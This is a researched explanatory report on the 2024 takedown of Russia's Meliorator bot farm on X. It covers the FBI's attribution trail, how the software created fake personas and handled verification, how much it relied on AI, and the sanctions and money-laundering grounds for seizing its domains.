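# The July 2024 Takedown of Russia's Meliorator Bot Farm

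## Who built the bot farm, and how do investigators know?

On 9 July 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. The accounts posed as ordinary people, many of them Americans, and posted messages that suited the Russian government. According to US officials, staff at the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed Meliorator, the software behind the accounts, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had later used it for his own purposes. US, Dutch and Canadian agencies published a technical report on Meliorator the same day.

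### Terms and institutions

An influence operation is an organised effort, often hidden, to shift public opinion or debate in another country. One tool for this is a bot farm, a set of fake social media accounts that operators create and run through shared software. Defense One's *US, allies take down Kremlin-backed AI bot farm* (2024) used the term for the network of automated accounts, while the Justice Department used it for the software package that creates them. Each account presents a persona, an invented person with a name, a place, a photo and opinions. Meliorator's personas included "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis and "Sue Williamson" of Gresham, a US city.

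RT, formerly Russia Today, is a broadcaster that the Russian government funds and directs. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada banned its broadcasts, and its US operation closed in March when the major television distributors dropped it. Federal prosecutors recount this history in *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of two RT employees. They also quote RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, who told Russian television in February 2024 that RT had since built "an entire empire of covert projects" aimed at Western audiences. The FSB, or Federal Security Service, is the main successor to the Soviet KGB.

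### From RT project to FSB tool

According to the Justice Department, RT's leadership had been looking since at least 2022 for ways to distribute information beyond its television news. An RT deputy editor-in-chief, whom the court papers call Individual A, led the development of software that could create fake personas in bulk and post through them. Individual B and others built the software. They hid their names and their location in Russia, and in April 2022 they began buying the infrastructure the project needed.

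News reports based on the FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement supporting its request for a warrant, differ on when the bot farm was proposed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the idea came from the chief of RT's "Directorate of Digital Journalism", apparently another title for Individual A, who pitched it to superiors in early 2022 and got their consent. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* places the pitch before 2022.

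US officials later described RT's covert work as a response to the Western bans. The purchases of April 2022 fit that explanation, since they came a month after RT lost its channels. But if Individual A pitched the bot farm before the invasion, RT wanted one while it could still broadcast in the West, and the bans at most made the project more urgent.

The FSB became involved about a year later. According to the Justice Department, an officer identified in court papers as FSB Officer 1 created and led a "private intelligence organization" in early 2023. He had the approval and financial support of the Presidential Administration (the president's executive office), which the department equates with the Kremlin. The organisation's members included RT employees, among them Individual A. The department said the organisation's true purpose was to advance the work of the FSB and the Russian government,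 partly by spreading disinformation through the bot farm's accounts.

According to Morgan (2024), in *DOJ Disrupts Suspected Russian Bot Farm*, the officer learned of RT's existing bot farm in 2023 and formed the organisation to partner with and co-opt it. Talking Points Memo added that the organisation later provided "investigative services" to RT, which gave the FSB a cover inside the broadcaster.

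It is less clear how far the FSB ran the accounts day to day. The Justice Department named the FSB as the bot farm's operator in the heading of its release, but in the body it wrote more cautiously that FSB Officer 1, Individual A and other members of the organisation "had access" to it. The department cited several posts from late 2023, after the organisation was formed, but did not attribute any of them to a particular operator.

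### Who approved what

According to the official account, RT's leadership approved the bot farm in 2022, and the Kremlin approved the private intelligence organisation about a year later, in 2023, and gave it financial support. CyberScoop reported the two approvals separately, but several other outlets treated them as one.

Courthouse News, in *Feds launch crackdown on Russian social media bots*, reported that the Presidential Administration had approved and funded the bot farm, but mistakenly described the FSB officer and the RT editor as one man. The Record, in *Russian state media uses covert software for disinformation bots, US warns*, reported that the Kremlin had approved and financed the bot farm's development, citing the agencies' joint advisory. That advisory, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), contains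 no such claim and does not mention the FSB. Morgan wrote that President Vladimir Putin himself had approved the organisation, but the Justice Department attributed the approval only to his administration.

Read with the approvals in the right places, the Justice Department's allegation is that a state broadcaster started a covert project on its own initiative and that the security service got involved once the project existed. The department has not alleged that the Kremlin ordered anyone to build an AI bot farm.

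### The FBI's trail

The investigation began when an unnamed US government agency told the FBI that RT executives had moved to create a bot farm. The agency pointed to two RT employees, one who had proposed the bot farm and one who had been building it since April 2022, and described how the FSB officer had recruited them both. According to Talking Points Memo's reading of the affidavit, the FBI then uncovered the scheme largely by trying to corroborate this tip. The agents therefore already had two people in mind when they began examining the technical records.

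Investigators first obtained from X the email addresses behind the suspect accounts. Many of the addresses used domains that the agents did not recognise. Anyone who controls a domain can create as many email addresses on it as they like, which makes it convenient for registering fake accounts. VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X* reports that 922 accounts used addresses at mlrtr.com and 46 used addresses at otanmail.com. The well-known total of 968 is therefore a count of the accounts that investigators could tie to these two domains, and the operators may have had others.

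The domain mlrtr.com also connects the accounts to the software. Its name is "Meliorator" without the vowels, but the stronger evidence is that, according to the joint advisory, the developers hosted Meliorator on one of its subdomains. The first internet address the agencies observed for the domain dates to 21 April 2022. According to the tip, building began that same month.

The FBI next looked into who had bought the domains. A provider in Arizona had sold them to someone using a false identity. VOA reported that the buyer of mlrtr.com posed as a Lithuanian resident named Milan Blokhin and connected through a Lithuanian VPN, a service that makes a user's traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

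The buyer's email account linked him to Russia despite his disguise. Talking Points Memo reported that someone had used an internet address in Russia to create a Google account associated with the domains. According to VOA, the buyer had also opened his email without the VPN, which exposed a location in Moscow. Google's records linked the registration to a name in Cyrillic script, a Russian phone number and an address at Yandex, a Russian internet company.

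The Google account listed a recovery address, a second email account through which a user can regain access to a locked one. People tend to enter an address that they really use. This second account listed a third as its own recovery address. Someone had created the third account in December 2015, more than six years before the bot farm's first domain came into use. It included a phone number, which the FBI traced to one of the two RT employees in the tip. CyberScoop described this person as Meliorator's lead developer, which fits Individual B and not Individual A.

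The tip and the technical trail support different parts of the story:

| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| The 968 accounts belonged together | Email addresses from X, all on two domains |
| The accounts belonged to Meliorator | The software's presence on one of those domains |
| The buyer used a false identity and was in Russia | Domain registration and Google records |
| An RT employee was behind the purchase | The chain of recovery addresses and the phone number |
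| Individual A proposed the bot farm and RT's leadership agreed | The tip |
| An FSB officer recruited RT staff into a new organisation | The tip |
| The Kremlin approved that organisation | The tip |

The claim of Kremlin financial support belongs with the last three rows. The Justice Department attributed it to the affidavits, but reporters' descriptions of the technical evidence include no payment from the Kremlin.

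The evidence for the upper half of the table is good. A third party could in principle have planted this trail to frame RT, but setting up an email account in 2015 for that purpose would have taken unusual patience. The last link is the weakest, because none of the reporters explains how the FBI knew that the phone number's owner worked at RT, and the FBI may have learned this from the same agency that supplied the tip. Even if it did, the trail confirms that a particular person was connected to the domains, which the agency could easily have got wrong, and this makes the rest of the tip somewhat more credible. The trail does not verify what the agency said about meetings and approvals inside RT, the FSB or the Kremlin, and outsiders cannot assess those claims while the agency and its sources remain secret.

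### The Dutch judgement and the Russian reply

On the day of the US announcement, the Dutch interior and defence ministers sent parliament an assessment of the Russian state's role by the Netherlands' own intelligence services (*Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie*, 2024). The civilian service, the AIVD, and the military service, the MIVD, considered it "very likely" both that the Russian government was involved in developing the software and that Russian operations had used it to influence public debate in the United States.

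The Dutch services had a direct interest in the case because the operation had used a server in the Netherlands. The ministers wrote that the two services had completed an investigation, but the services had worked closely with the FBI, so their judgement is not fully independent of the American one. It is also much less specific. The ministers did not name RT or the FSB, mention the private intelligence organisation or set out the underlying evidence. Their letter therefore supports the general claim of state involvement but not the account of who approved what.

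RT responded with jokes about farming. In a statement to the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, quoted by Defense One, RT's communications chief claimed to enjoy tending a dacha with tomatoes and strawberries, "sadly without any help from the FSB". On 10 July RT's press service told reporters that working on the farm was "a favorite pastime of millions of Russians". VOA noted that the press service neither confirmed nor denied the FBI's findings.

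The state news agency RIA Novosti responded more firmly, writing that Western accusers of Russia never present evidence. VOA rated this false, and the domains, email accounts and phone numbers that investigators traced support that rating. VOA also treated a February 2024 remark by Simonyan as a boast about bot farms. She had said that RT creates many information sources with no visible link to it and replaces them when they are shut down. She was openly admitting to covert publishing, but she spoke of "sources" and "channels", which could equally mean websites or video accounts, and she did not mention Meliorator.

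### Charges and sanctions since July 2024

The Justice Department charged nobody when it announced the takedown, and it described its investigation as ongoing. To get a warrant, an agent has to show a judge probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, and nobody argues the other side at that stage. In a separate Russian hacking case, the department said that an affidavit supporting a seizure warrant is merely an allegation. The same caution applies to all the FBI's allegations about Individual A, Individual B and FSB Officer 1.

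In September 2024 the US government took a series of measures against RT that named individuals. The indictment of Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva concerns a different project, in which prosecutors say RT employees secretly sent nearly $10 million to a video company in Tennessee. On 4 September the U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on six RT executives and employees, including Simonyan and two deputy editors-in-chief. In its announcement, *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response*, it alleged that one of the deputies acts on behalf of the FSB, but it did not mention Meliorator or the bot farm, or identify anyone as Individual A. The job title does not identify Individual A either, because RT has several deputy editors-in-chief.

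A closer parallel appears in the U.S. State Department's *Alerting the World to RT's Global Covert Activities* (13 September 2024), which alleged that in spring 2023 the Russian government had embedded within RT an entity with cyber capabilities and ties to Russian intelligence. The department said that much of its new information on RT came from RT's own employees. The entity resembles the private intelligence organisation described by the FBI in its date, its intelligence connection and its use of RT as cover. But the State Department did not say that the two were the same body, and Atwood, Lyngaas and Conte reported the bot farm as a separate scheme in *Biden administration unveils new evidence of RT's key role*.

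Differing accounts of what RT's leaders knew also cast some doubt on the idea that the two bodies were the same. Talking Points Memo understood the affidavit to mean that the officer had concealed the FSB's involvement from RT, but the State Department alleged that Simonyan and one of her deputies knew about the embedded entity. If the two bodies were one, either RT's leaders learned of the FSB's involvement at some point or one of these accounts is wrong. James Rubin, who coordinated the State Department's work against foreign propaganda, said "I can't answer that" when asked whether the embedded unit was still active.

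## How did Meliorator work, and how much of it was AI?

The bot farm's day-to-day operators ran its accounts through Meliorator, and most of what outsiders know about the program comes from the joint advisory by the FBI and its Dutch and Canadian partners. The advisory describes the program's parts, reproduces fragments of its code and explains how its accounts behaved. Because the agencies had the code, their description of how the program worked is firmer than the allegations about who approved it. They were much less precise about its use of AI.

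### The control panel and the back end

Operators connected to Meliorator through a remote desktop, which shows a distant computer's screen on the user's own. There they used Brigadir, a control panel whose name is Russian for "foreman". It had one tab for "souls", the stored identities behind the fake accounts, and another for "thoughts", the actions the program could carry out on behalf of the souls.

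The back end, Taras, carried out the tasks that operators requested in Brigadir. According to the FBI, it consisted of many files that worked only together. One central file drew together the tools and databases the program needed, and another gathered and ran the automation tools. In *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced “Meliorator” software*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described Taras as a "seeding tool" for spreading disinformation through the profiles.

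A "thought" was an automated scenario, such as liking a post or sharing a video, that an operator could apply to one soul or to a whole group. The accounts therefore had less independence than the name suggests. One person could make many accounts push the same message without logging in to each one. Some thoughts were for routine tasks, such as registering a new account or logging in to an existing one.

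### From a template to a first repost

One of the personas that the Justice Department made public was "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis. Nobody has published the program's record of how it created the persona, but the advisory contains enough detail to reconstruct the likely steps.

An operator would have started in the souls tab by choosing an archetype, a template for a person with a particular political outlook. The operator could also set individual details, and the program filled in the rest with an algorithm that matched the persona's location, political views and biography to the archetype. This also let the program group accounts with similar politics. Taras then saved the finished identity in a database and registered it on X.

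The program gave each persona a proxy, an intermediate computer that passes on traffic under its own internet address. It first checked its records for a suitable proxy and, if it found none, searched for an open one in the right country. When Abbott registered on X, his connection would therefore have appeared to come from the United States rather than Russia. The program seems to have matched proxies only by country, so a persona from Minneapolis could have appeared to be in Florida.

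He also needed an email address, because X checks new accounts by emailing them a code. X assumes that a person who can read the mailbox is a real user. Anyone who wanted a thousand mailboxes from a large provider such as Google would first have to get past that provider's defences. Meliorator's operators avoided this by using addresses at their own two domains, where the mail arrived on the same server as the software. When X sent a code, the program automatically picked it out of the message and returned it to X.

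The program completed X's verification as required, although the FBI called this a way to bypass it. An emailed code proves only that someone controls an address, so it cannot show whether each address belongs to a different person. The method's weakness was that every account depended on the domains, which the FBI later seized.

According to the agencies' technical tables, mlrtr.com received its mail through a commercial service for about six weeks in spring 2022, then switched to its own mail server on 3 June. The second domain, otanmail.com, appeared in June 2023, some months after the FSB officer is said to have formed his organisation. The agencies did not explain why the operators wanted another domain. From July 2023 both domains used the same server address, and when mlrtr.com moved to a new address in January 2024, otanmail.com moved to it within days. The shared addresses are good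 evidence that one group ran both domains.

Once Abbott's account was live, an operator could choose a thought for him. For a first repost, the program would log in as Abbott and share someone else's post, so nobody had to write anything. Later activity could be just as simple. In November 2023 the account posted a video in which President Putin called parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania gifts from Russia, with the caption "Poland is Stalin's gift to the Poles". The agencies did not explain whether a person or the program selected the video.

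### Three kinds of account

The developers gave each account one of three permanent roles. One role was the full profile, which had a profile photo, cover photo, name, location and short biography indicating the persona's politics. Full profiles were the most active accounts, and operators relied on them to spread material. Abbott was probably one, since he had a home city and posts of his own.

Near-empty profiles had little more than a user name. They posted hardly anything original, and operators used them to like what others had shared. Likes make a post look popular, and few readers check who gave them, so these accounts didn't need a convincing biography.

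For the remaining accounts, the developers used real-world data. Some of it came from a web crawler, a program that automatically collects information from websites, which the FBI linked to a site called Nemezida. Molas (2025), in *Doxing*, described "NemeZida" as a Russian hacker project that had revealed the identities of 800 Ukrainian soldiers involved in the attack on Russia's Kursk region. The name is Russian for Nemesis. *Project Nemesis*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, deals with doxxing (publishing people's private details without their consent) and probably covers the same project.

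The agencies did not specify what data the developers took from Nemezida, or whether any account copied a living person. Records of Ukrainian soldiers would be a poor basis for invented Americans, but the bot farm also targeted audiences in Ukraine and several European countries, and the developers drew on other data collections. The agencies judged that the accounts built this way looked the most legitimate. These accounts posted a lot, gathered followers and repeated disinformation from both bots and ordinary users.

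### Attempts to look ordinary

The personas also had to behave like real users. Most of the accounts they followed had more than 100,000 followers. The FBI considered this necessary for avoiding detection but did not explain why. A likely reason is that a new follower is harder to notice on a very large account than on one with 200 followers. The personas also followed genuine accounts that matched the interests and politics in their own biographies. The exceptions to the 100,000-follower rule were other bots and public figures, such as well-known politicians, whom a person interested in US politics would follow.

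Meliorator could receive and answer direct messages, but it generally avoided them because they would have required real-time replies. Fake personas are most likely to be exposed in private conversations, a risk the operators evidently preferred not to take.

Whenever a browser loads a page, it sends the site a user agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser and operating system. In an attempt at concealment, Meliorator's developers made this string the same for every persona. As a result, X received the same string from accounts that supposedly belonged to unconnected people in different countries.

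The agencies therefore advised platforms to review accounts with suspicious signatures. A shared signature is weak evidence on its own, because many real people use the same version of the same browser. It is much stronger evidence when the accounts also have email addresses at the same obscure domain, and X could see both the signatures and the addresses.

### How much of it was AI?

When the US government announced the takedown, FBI director Christopher Wray called the bot farm "Generative AI-enhanced". Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images or other material. Wray said Russia had intended to use the bot farm to spread "AI-generated foreign disinformation", which suggests that AI was to produce the propaganda itself.

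The U.S. Department of Justice made the narrower claim in the same release that the bot farm had used "elements of AI" to create fictitious profiles. It also cited a definition from the court documents in which AI components such as "image production or text generation" enhance bot farms. That definition covers bot farms in general and does not specify which of these components Meliorator had.

The joint advisory is the best public evidence on the point, and it supports the narrower claim:

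| Part of the operation | What the agencies documented | Was it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile photos | AI-made images on full profiles | Yes, but the tool is unclear |
| Names and biographies | Faker, and an algorithm tied to the archetype | Probably not |
| Wording of messages | Topic and framing matched to the archetype | Unknown |
| Likes, reposts and comments | Automated scenarios | No sign of it |
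| Registration and email codes | Conventional code | No |
| Profiles based on collected data | A web crawler and other data collections | No, according to the agencies |

The profile photos are the clearest case of AI use, but the agencies' account of how they were made is confusing. The agencies wrote that AI technologies had generated the photos, and then that the tool used was Faker, a free, open-source program. Several programs have that name, and the agencies did not specify which one they meant. The best-known version for the JavaScript programming language is not an AI system. Its developers say on their project page that it produces realistic names, addresses and phone numbers so that programmers can test software without using real customers' data. It picks random entries from stored data for each human language, and entering the same starting number again produces the same results.

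This version of Faker could not create a face in July 2024 either. Its image functions returned links to existing pictures, including users' avatars on the programming site GitHub, according to Faker's *Image*, the documentation for the version current at the time. The developers added AI portraits only in February 2025, seven months after the takedown, following matthewmayer's proposal in *feat(image): add AI-generated avatars* (2024). The requests this change settled included one for generated images in place of photos of real people. Even now, the portraits are a fixed set made in advance with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, according to the current edition of Faker's *Image*.

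If Meliorator used the JavaScript Faker, the AI photos must have come from somewhere else. The developers may have connected Faker to a separate source of generated faces, or used another program with a similar name. Or the agencies may have mistaken ordinary stock pictures for AI images. The first two explanations seem more likely, since investigators could examine the photos, but the advisory does not settle the matter.

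The evidence that AI wrote the personas' text is weaker. The FBI wrote that the personas could produce original posts and formulate messages whose topic and framing suited their archetype. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do this, but so could a stock of ready-made messages sorted by political type. The agencies named no language model and published no post that they attributed to one. According to Talking Points Memo, the affidavit cites only two posts, and both were videos of Putin, which needed little or no new text. The program also avoided direct messages, which is slight evidence against a language model because chatbots are good at quick replies.

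None of this rules out AI-written posts, since the agencies printed only short extracts of the code and may have withheld other evidence. But the published evidence supports Wray's phrase "Generative AI-enhanced" only for the photos. His reference to AI-generated disinformation describes an intention, and the evidence does not show that anyone carried it out.

The agencies thought the profiles based on collected data looked most authentic, and they described these as having "no AI-ties", so the AI label also fits the most convincing accounts poorly. They published no follower counts or other measurements to support the comparison. Still, real data has an advantage here because it contains irregular details that an automatic template tends to lack.

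Much of Meliorator's design is older than generative AI. On his personal blog, Boucher quoted a 2010 US Air Force request for software that would give each user ten personas, each with a background and history, that could appear to come from nearly anywhere in the world. Meliorator went further by automating what the accounts did, but the idea of giving invented people biographies and matching locations was at least 12 years old when RT's developers began work.

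Some commentators nevertheless credited AI with most of the operation. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* that Russia had used AI to create over 1,000 fake American profiles. Investigators identified 968 accounts, reported that they posed as people of several nationalities, and tied only some of them to AI. Harding also argued that Russia had proved AI could trick platforms into taking bots for people, but the trick the agencies described was the handling of email codes, which doesn't need AI. She warned more broadly that AI can write a message, adapt it to different audiences and distribute it within hours of an event. That was a reasonable forecast, but Meliorator is not known to have done this.

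Bond (2024), in *How Russia is using artificial intelligence in its propaganda operations*, reported that the Meliorator operation had used AI to create fake accounts, and distinguished it from others that used chatbots to write posts. She said the main benefit of AI in propaganda was lower cost, because it replaces some human labour. Clement Briens, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told her that AI-assisted propaganda in general could cut costs more than a hundredfold compared with paying professional trolls. In Meliorator's case, most of the saving probably came from conventional automation, which registered the accounts, logged them in and made them post.

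### Plans for Facebook and Instagram

As of June 2024, Meliorator worked only on X. The FBI and its partners believed its developers meant to expand it to other platforms, because the code for the thoughts tab mentioned Facebook and Instagram. They also noted that the method for returning emailed verification codes would be easy to adapt to any platform with a similar check.

CyberScoop reported this as evidence that the developers were already working on the expansion, which is a little stronger than the agencies' wording. The references in the code could be the start of a working feature or a note for later, and the agencies found no Meliorator accounts on either platform. The developers had been building the software for more than two years by then. Each new platform would have needed new scripts for registering, logging in and posting, as well as ways around its defences against fake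 accounts.

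## How was the bot farm shut down, and on what legal grounds?

The authorities began the takedown about two weeks before the public learned of it on 9 July 2024. Dutch agencies dealt with a server, the FBI with the two domains, and X with the accounts.

### From 24 June to 9 July

The Dutch government said the operation was disrupted on 24 June. In their letter to parliament, the ministers credited the FBI, the US Cyber National Mission Force (a military unit), the two Dutch intelligence services and the Dutch National Police. They mentioned a server in the Netherlands but did not say what happened to it. Techzine's *Netherlands disrupts Russian disinformation campaign* reported that the Dutch services and police had taken the server offline, presumably on 24 June, and that it had hosted the tools for creating fake X accounts.

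The ministers saw no indication that the campaign had tried to influence public debate in the Netherlands or elsewhere in Europe. Yet the joint advisory, which the Dutch services helped write, lists the Netherlands, Poland, Germany and Spain among the countries "to and about" which RT affiliates spread disinformation. Posts about the Netherlands could have been meant for Americans, which would partly reconcile the two statements. The server gave the Dutch agencies a reason to act even if the campaign had no Dutch audience.

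On 27 June a federal court in Arizona issued the US warrants. According to CyberScoop, they ordered Namecheap, which had sold the two domains, to redirect them to servers under the FBI's control. Namecheap is in Phoenix, which is why the warrants came from an Arizona court.

The Justice Department unsealed the FBI's affidavits on 9 July, 12 days after the warrants. It did not explain the delay. In a later Russian case, the department waited five days. *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain* (Boyle, Pustilnik and Drell, 2025) suggests that the department was probably dealing with the domain companies while that warrant was still secret. The same may have happened in the Meliorator case.

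The agencies published their joint advisory on 9 July too, and some reporters took its list of authors for a list of the organisations that had carried out the takedown. The two lists differ:

| Organisation | Documented part in the takedown | Co-wrote the advisory? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigated, sought the warrants, took control of the domains | Yes |
| US Cyber National Mission Force | Joined the disruption of 24 June; its tasks are not public | Yes |
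| AIVD and MIVD | Investigated, and took the server offline with the police | Yes |
| Dutch National Police | Took the server offline with the two services | Yes |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | None | Yes |
| US Justice Department | Handled the court case | No |
| Namecheap | Received the court's order to redirect the domains | No |
| X | Gave the FBI account data and suspended accounts | No |

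The Independent's *US claims to bust ‘Russian bot farm’ spreading propaganda on X* described the Canadian centre as one of three bodies that conducted the investigation, but the Dutch ministers did not name Canada among the operational partners. Canada's documented contribution is the advisory, though its officials may have helped in ways that are not public.

### How the domain seizure worked

A domain name such as mlrtr.com stands for the numerical address of a server. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written for a later case, an FBI agent compared the system that translates names into addresses to a phone book. A customer rents a name from a registrar, which was Namecheap for mlrtr.com, and tells the registrar which address the name should lead to. A separate organisation, the registry, manages all names with the same ending. For .com,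 this is the US company VeriSign.

To seize a domain, the government has a registrar or registry change the domain's DNS record, which points to the owner's server. Nobody needs to find or touch the server itself, which can be anywhere in the world. In an unrelated case from October 2024, a typically worded warrant required Namecheap to take "all reasonable measures" to redirect two domains to substitute servers at the FBI's direction (US Department of Justice, 2024).

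Meliorator's two domains mattered because they received X's verification codes by email. After the redirection, those emails would no longer reach the operators, who would be unable to pass X's checks or create new profiles with addresses at those domains. An FBI official quoted by CyberScoop expected the seizure to have "a significant impact" for this reason.

The developers had already moved mlrtr.com to a new address several times, so if only the server had been removed, they could have rented another and pointed the domain at it. Seizing the domains prevented that, but it did not remove any existing accounts. Only X could stop those, and an account that was already logged in could probably have gone on posting until X next asked for a code.

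### What happened to the 968 accounts

The US government searched 968 X accounts but did not seize them, as SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) pointed out. A search warrant obliges a company to hand over data about an account, but it doesn't give the government control of the account or take down its posts. Two other outlets incorrectly reported seizures the same day in July 2024: The Independent said the government had seized all 968 accounts, and CyberScoop said it had seized "hundreds."

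According to the U.S. Department of Justice, X had identified and suspended "a significant number" of the bot farm's accounts before the government acted. X then voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts named in the court documents because they violated its terms of service.

Neither X nor the department published the number of accounts in each group, so it is hard to judge X's defences or the value of the takedown. If X had already caught 900 of the accounts, its ordinary checks were working fairly well and the government's action removed only the few that were left, but if it had caught 100, most of the network had escaped notice, in some cases perhaps for two years.

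The department credited X with identifying accounts itself, but did not say whether X did so before or after the FBI asked the company for email addresses. That request, reported by Talking Points Memo, would have shown X where to look.

### Sanctions and money laundering

The Justice Department argued that the operators had obtained American services that sanctions barred them from having. It described the accounts' posts as disinformation but did not claim that they were illegal because they were false. US law does not generally make it a crime to spread false political claims.

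The first part of the case rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the president to impose economic sanctions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Americans may not supply goods or services to a person or organisation on the Treasury's sanctions list unless the Treasury permits it. The FSB was on the list, and a domain name from an American company is a service, so the Justice Department said that the FSB's use of the two domains violated IEEPA.

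IEEPA also makes it a crime to cause someone else to break the sanctions. A buyer who hides behind a false identity can therefore be guilty even when the seller is not, so the case did not depend on Namecheap knowing who its customer was. Morgan reported a related allegation that the RT editor had failed to clear the domain purchases with the Treasury's sanctions office.

The second part of the case concerns the payments. Money laundering usually means disguising the proceeds of a crime, but US law also covers "promotional" laundering, which is moving money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including IEEPA violations. Boyle and colleagues, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, noted that prosecutors do not have to prove that the money itself came from crime. An ordinary payment to a registrar is enough if the sender is abroad and intends it to further a sanctions violation.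 The FBI agent in the Meliorator case used this reasoning in the affidavit passage that Courthouse News quoted.

The laundering claim is useful to prosecutors because US forfeiture law lets the government seize property "involved in" money laundering. In the later Russian case, the FBI explicitly applied this to domains. The US Department of Justice has also seized domains on other grounds. In October 2020 it seized 92 domains linked to Liberty Front Press, an Iranian influence network, and explained in a later affidavit that they were, or derived from, the proceeds of violations of IEEPA and the law on foreign agents.

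The department's theory fits otanmail.com better than mlrtr.com. The operators were using mlrtr.com well before the FSB became involved in early 2023, at a time when RT's leaders were not yet under US sanctions. They added otanmail.com only in June 2023. Because the department based the IEEPA violation on the FSB's use of the domains, it did not have to show that the first purchase was illegal. The laundering claim still requires a payment made for the FSB's benefit, and the department did not specify in its announcement which payments it meant. They could include renewal fees for mlrtr.com, because customers rent domains for a limited time.

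The FBI could have seized the domains on these grounds even if every post had been accurate. It would have had no such case against a group that published the same false posts but was not under sanctions and paid a registrar outside the United States.

### The Doppelganger seizure and the limits of the method

Two months later the US Department of Justice used the same legal theory on a larger scale. *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* announced the seizure of 32 domains belonging to an influence operation known as Doppelganger. The department alleged that three Russian organisations had run it under the direction of the Presidential Administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff.

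Doppelganger used its domains as websites. Some, such as washingtonpost.pm, imitated real news organisations, and others carried invented media brands. Seizing them therefore removed the pages that readers saw, whereas people who came across Meliorator's personas on X had no reason to know that mlrtr.com existed.

The legal case was also stronger. The US government had sanctioned Kiriyenko in March 2021, well before the operation began, so it was clearer that sanctions applied when the operators bought the domains. It sanctioned two of the organisations, Social Design Agency and Structura, in March 2024. The department could also rely on trademark law, because the fake news sites used registered names. It cited no comparable second ground against Meliorator.

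No court has heard an opponent challenge the main legal argument in either case. Boyle and colleagues called the Justice Department's money laundering approach novel, and doubted that the department would want to defend it in a prominent dispute without a more conventional legal ground as well. They also observed that the department had mostly chosen targets unlikely to contest a seizure, such as alleged foreign intelligence agents. An FSB officer is very unlikely to go to an Arizona court to reclaim his domain.

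When the operators are in Russia, seizing their domains leaves them free, with their money and copies of the software. They can buy another domain within minutes and choose a registrar outside the United States. Boyle and colleagues noted that US authorities find seizures abroad more complicated, even in friendly countries. All but two of the registries in the Doppelganger warrant were American, and the others were in Finland and Palau, which, unlike Russia, generally cooperate with US law enforcement.

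Seizing servers abroad requires help from the country where they are located. In a September 2024 case against the cryptocurrency exchanges Cryptex and PM2BTC, US authorities seized domains and Dutch authorities seized servers, much as they had with Meliorator. Such cooperation can make an operation slower and more expensive to run, but it cannot prevent the operators from starting again.

### Advice to platforms

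The FBI and its partners addressed the advisory to social media companies, which can make a restart harder. They made four recommendations, all of them voluntary:

| Recommendation | Likely effect on a program like Meliorator |
|---|---|
| Check that a human being creates and operates each account and follows the platform's rules | Large if the check is strict, because a few operators ran many personas |
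| Review and upgrade authentication and verification | Large if an emailed code is no longer enough |
| Identify and review users with suspicious user agent strings | Useful until the developers change the string |
| Make accounts secure by default, with multi-factor login, privacy settings, removal of personal data shared without consent, and clear rules | Small, since Meliorator could answer emailed codes automatically |

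There is little evidence that platforms followed this advice. X has not publicly attributed any changes to the advisory, and neither have Facebook or Instagram, the platforms mentioned in Meliorator's code. They may have made changes quietly, since such companies rarely describe their defences in detail.

X's best-known form of verification fell short of the first recommendation. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* explains that the European Commission objected to X using blue checkmarks to mark accounts as verified without sufficiently checking who operated them. X has since changed the label from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The new label is less misleading, but the change does not give X any more information about who runs an account.

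The first recommendation also raises a privacy problem. The agencies compared the checks they proposed to "Know Your Customer" rules, under which banks verify their clients' identities. On a social network, this could mean collecting identity documents from millions of people to find a few thousand fake accounts. A leak of those documents would harm real users, and people with good reason to hide their names, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, might stop posting. Two Dutch members of parliament, Kati Piri and Barbara Kathmann, raised the general issue three days after the takedown was announced, asking how the government could act against disinformation while respecting the privacy of innocent internet users.

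Identity checks would not catch everything either. Doppelganger also used influencers, and a real person paid to spread propaganda would pass any test of being human.

The Meliorator case is a better argument for selective checks. X could see the accounts' shared email domains and user agent string without asking anyone for identification. A platform could use such signs to find suspicious accounts and require stronger proof of identity only for those. This would spare most users and still catch networks built as carelessly as this one, though more careful operators would leave fewer signs.

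### What European law requires of hosts and of X

In *Vragen van de leden Piri en Kathmann* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), two members of the Dutch parliament asked whether the Netherlands had a special responsibility as a host of servers used in Russian campaigns. The Dutch interior minister, Judith Uitermark, replied on 2 October 2024 by setting out companies' duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

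A hosting company is in principle not liable for what its customers store. It must give people a way to report illegal content, and once it learns that it is hosting such content, it must promptly remove it or block access to it. Uitermark added that a company that only rents out servers usually cannot remove individual items. It can shut down a whole server or website, but that is often less proportionate.

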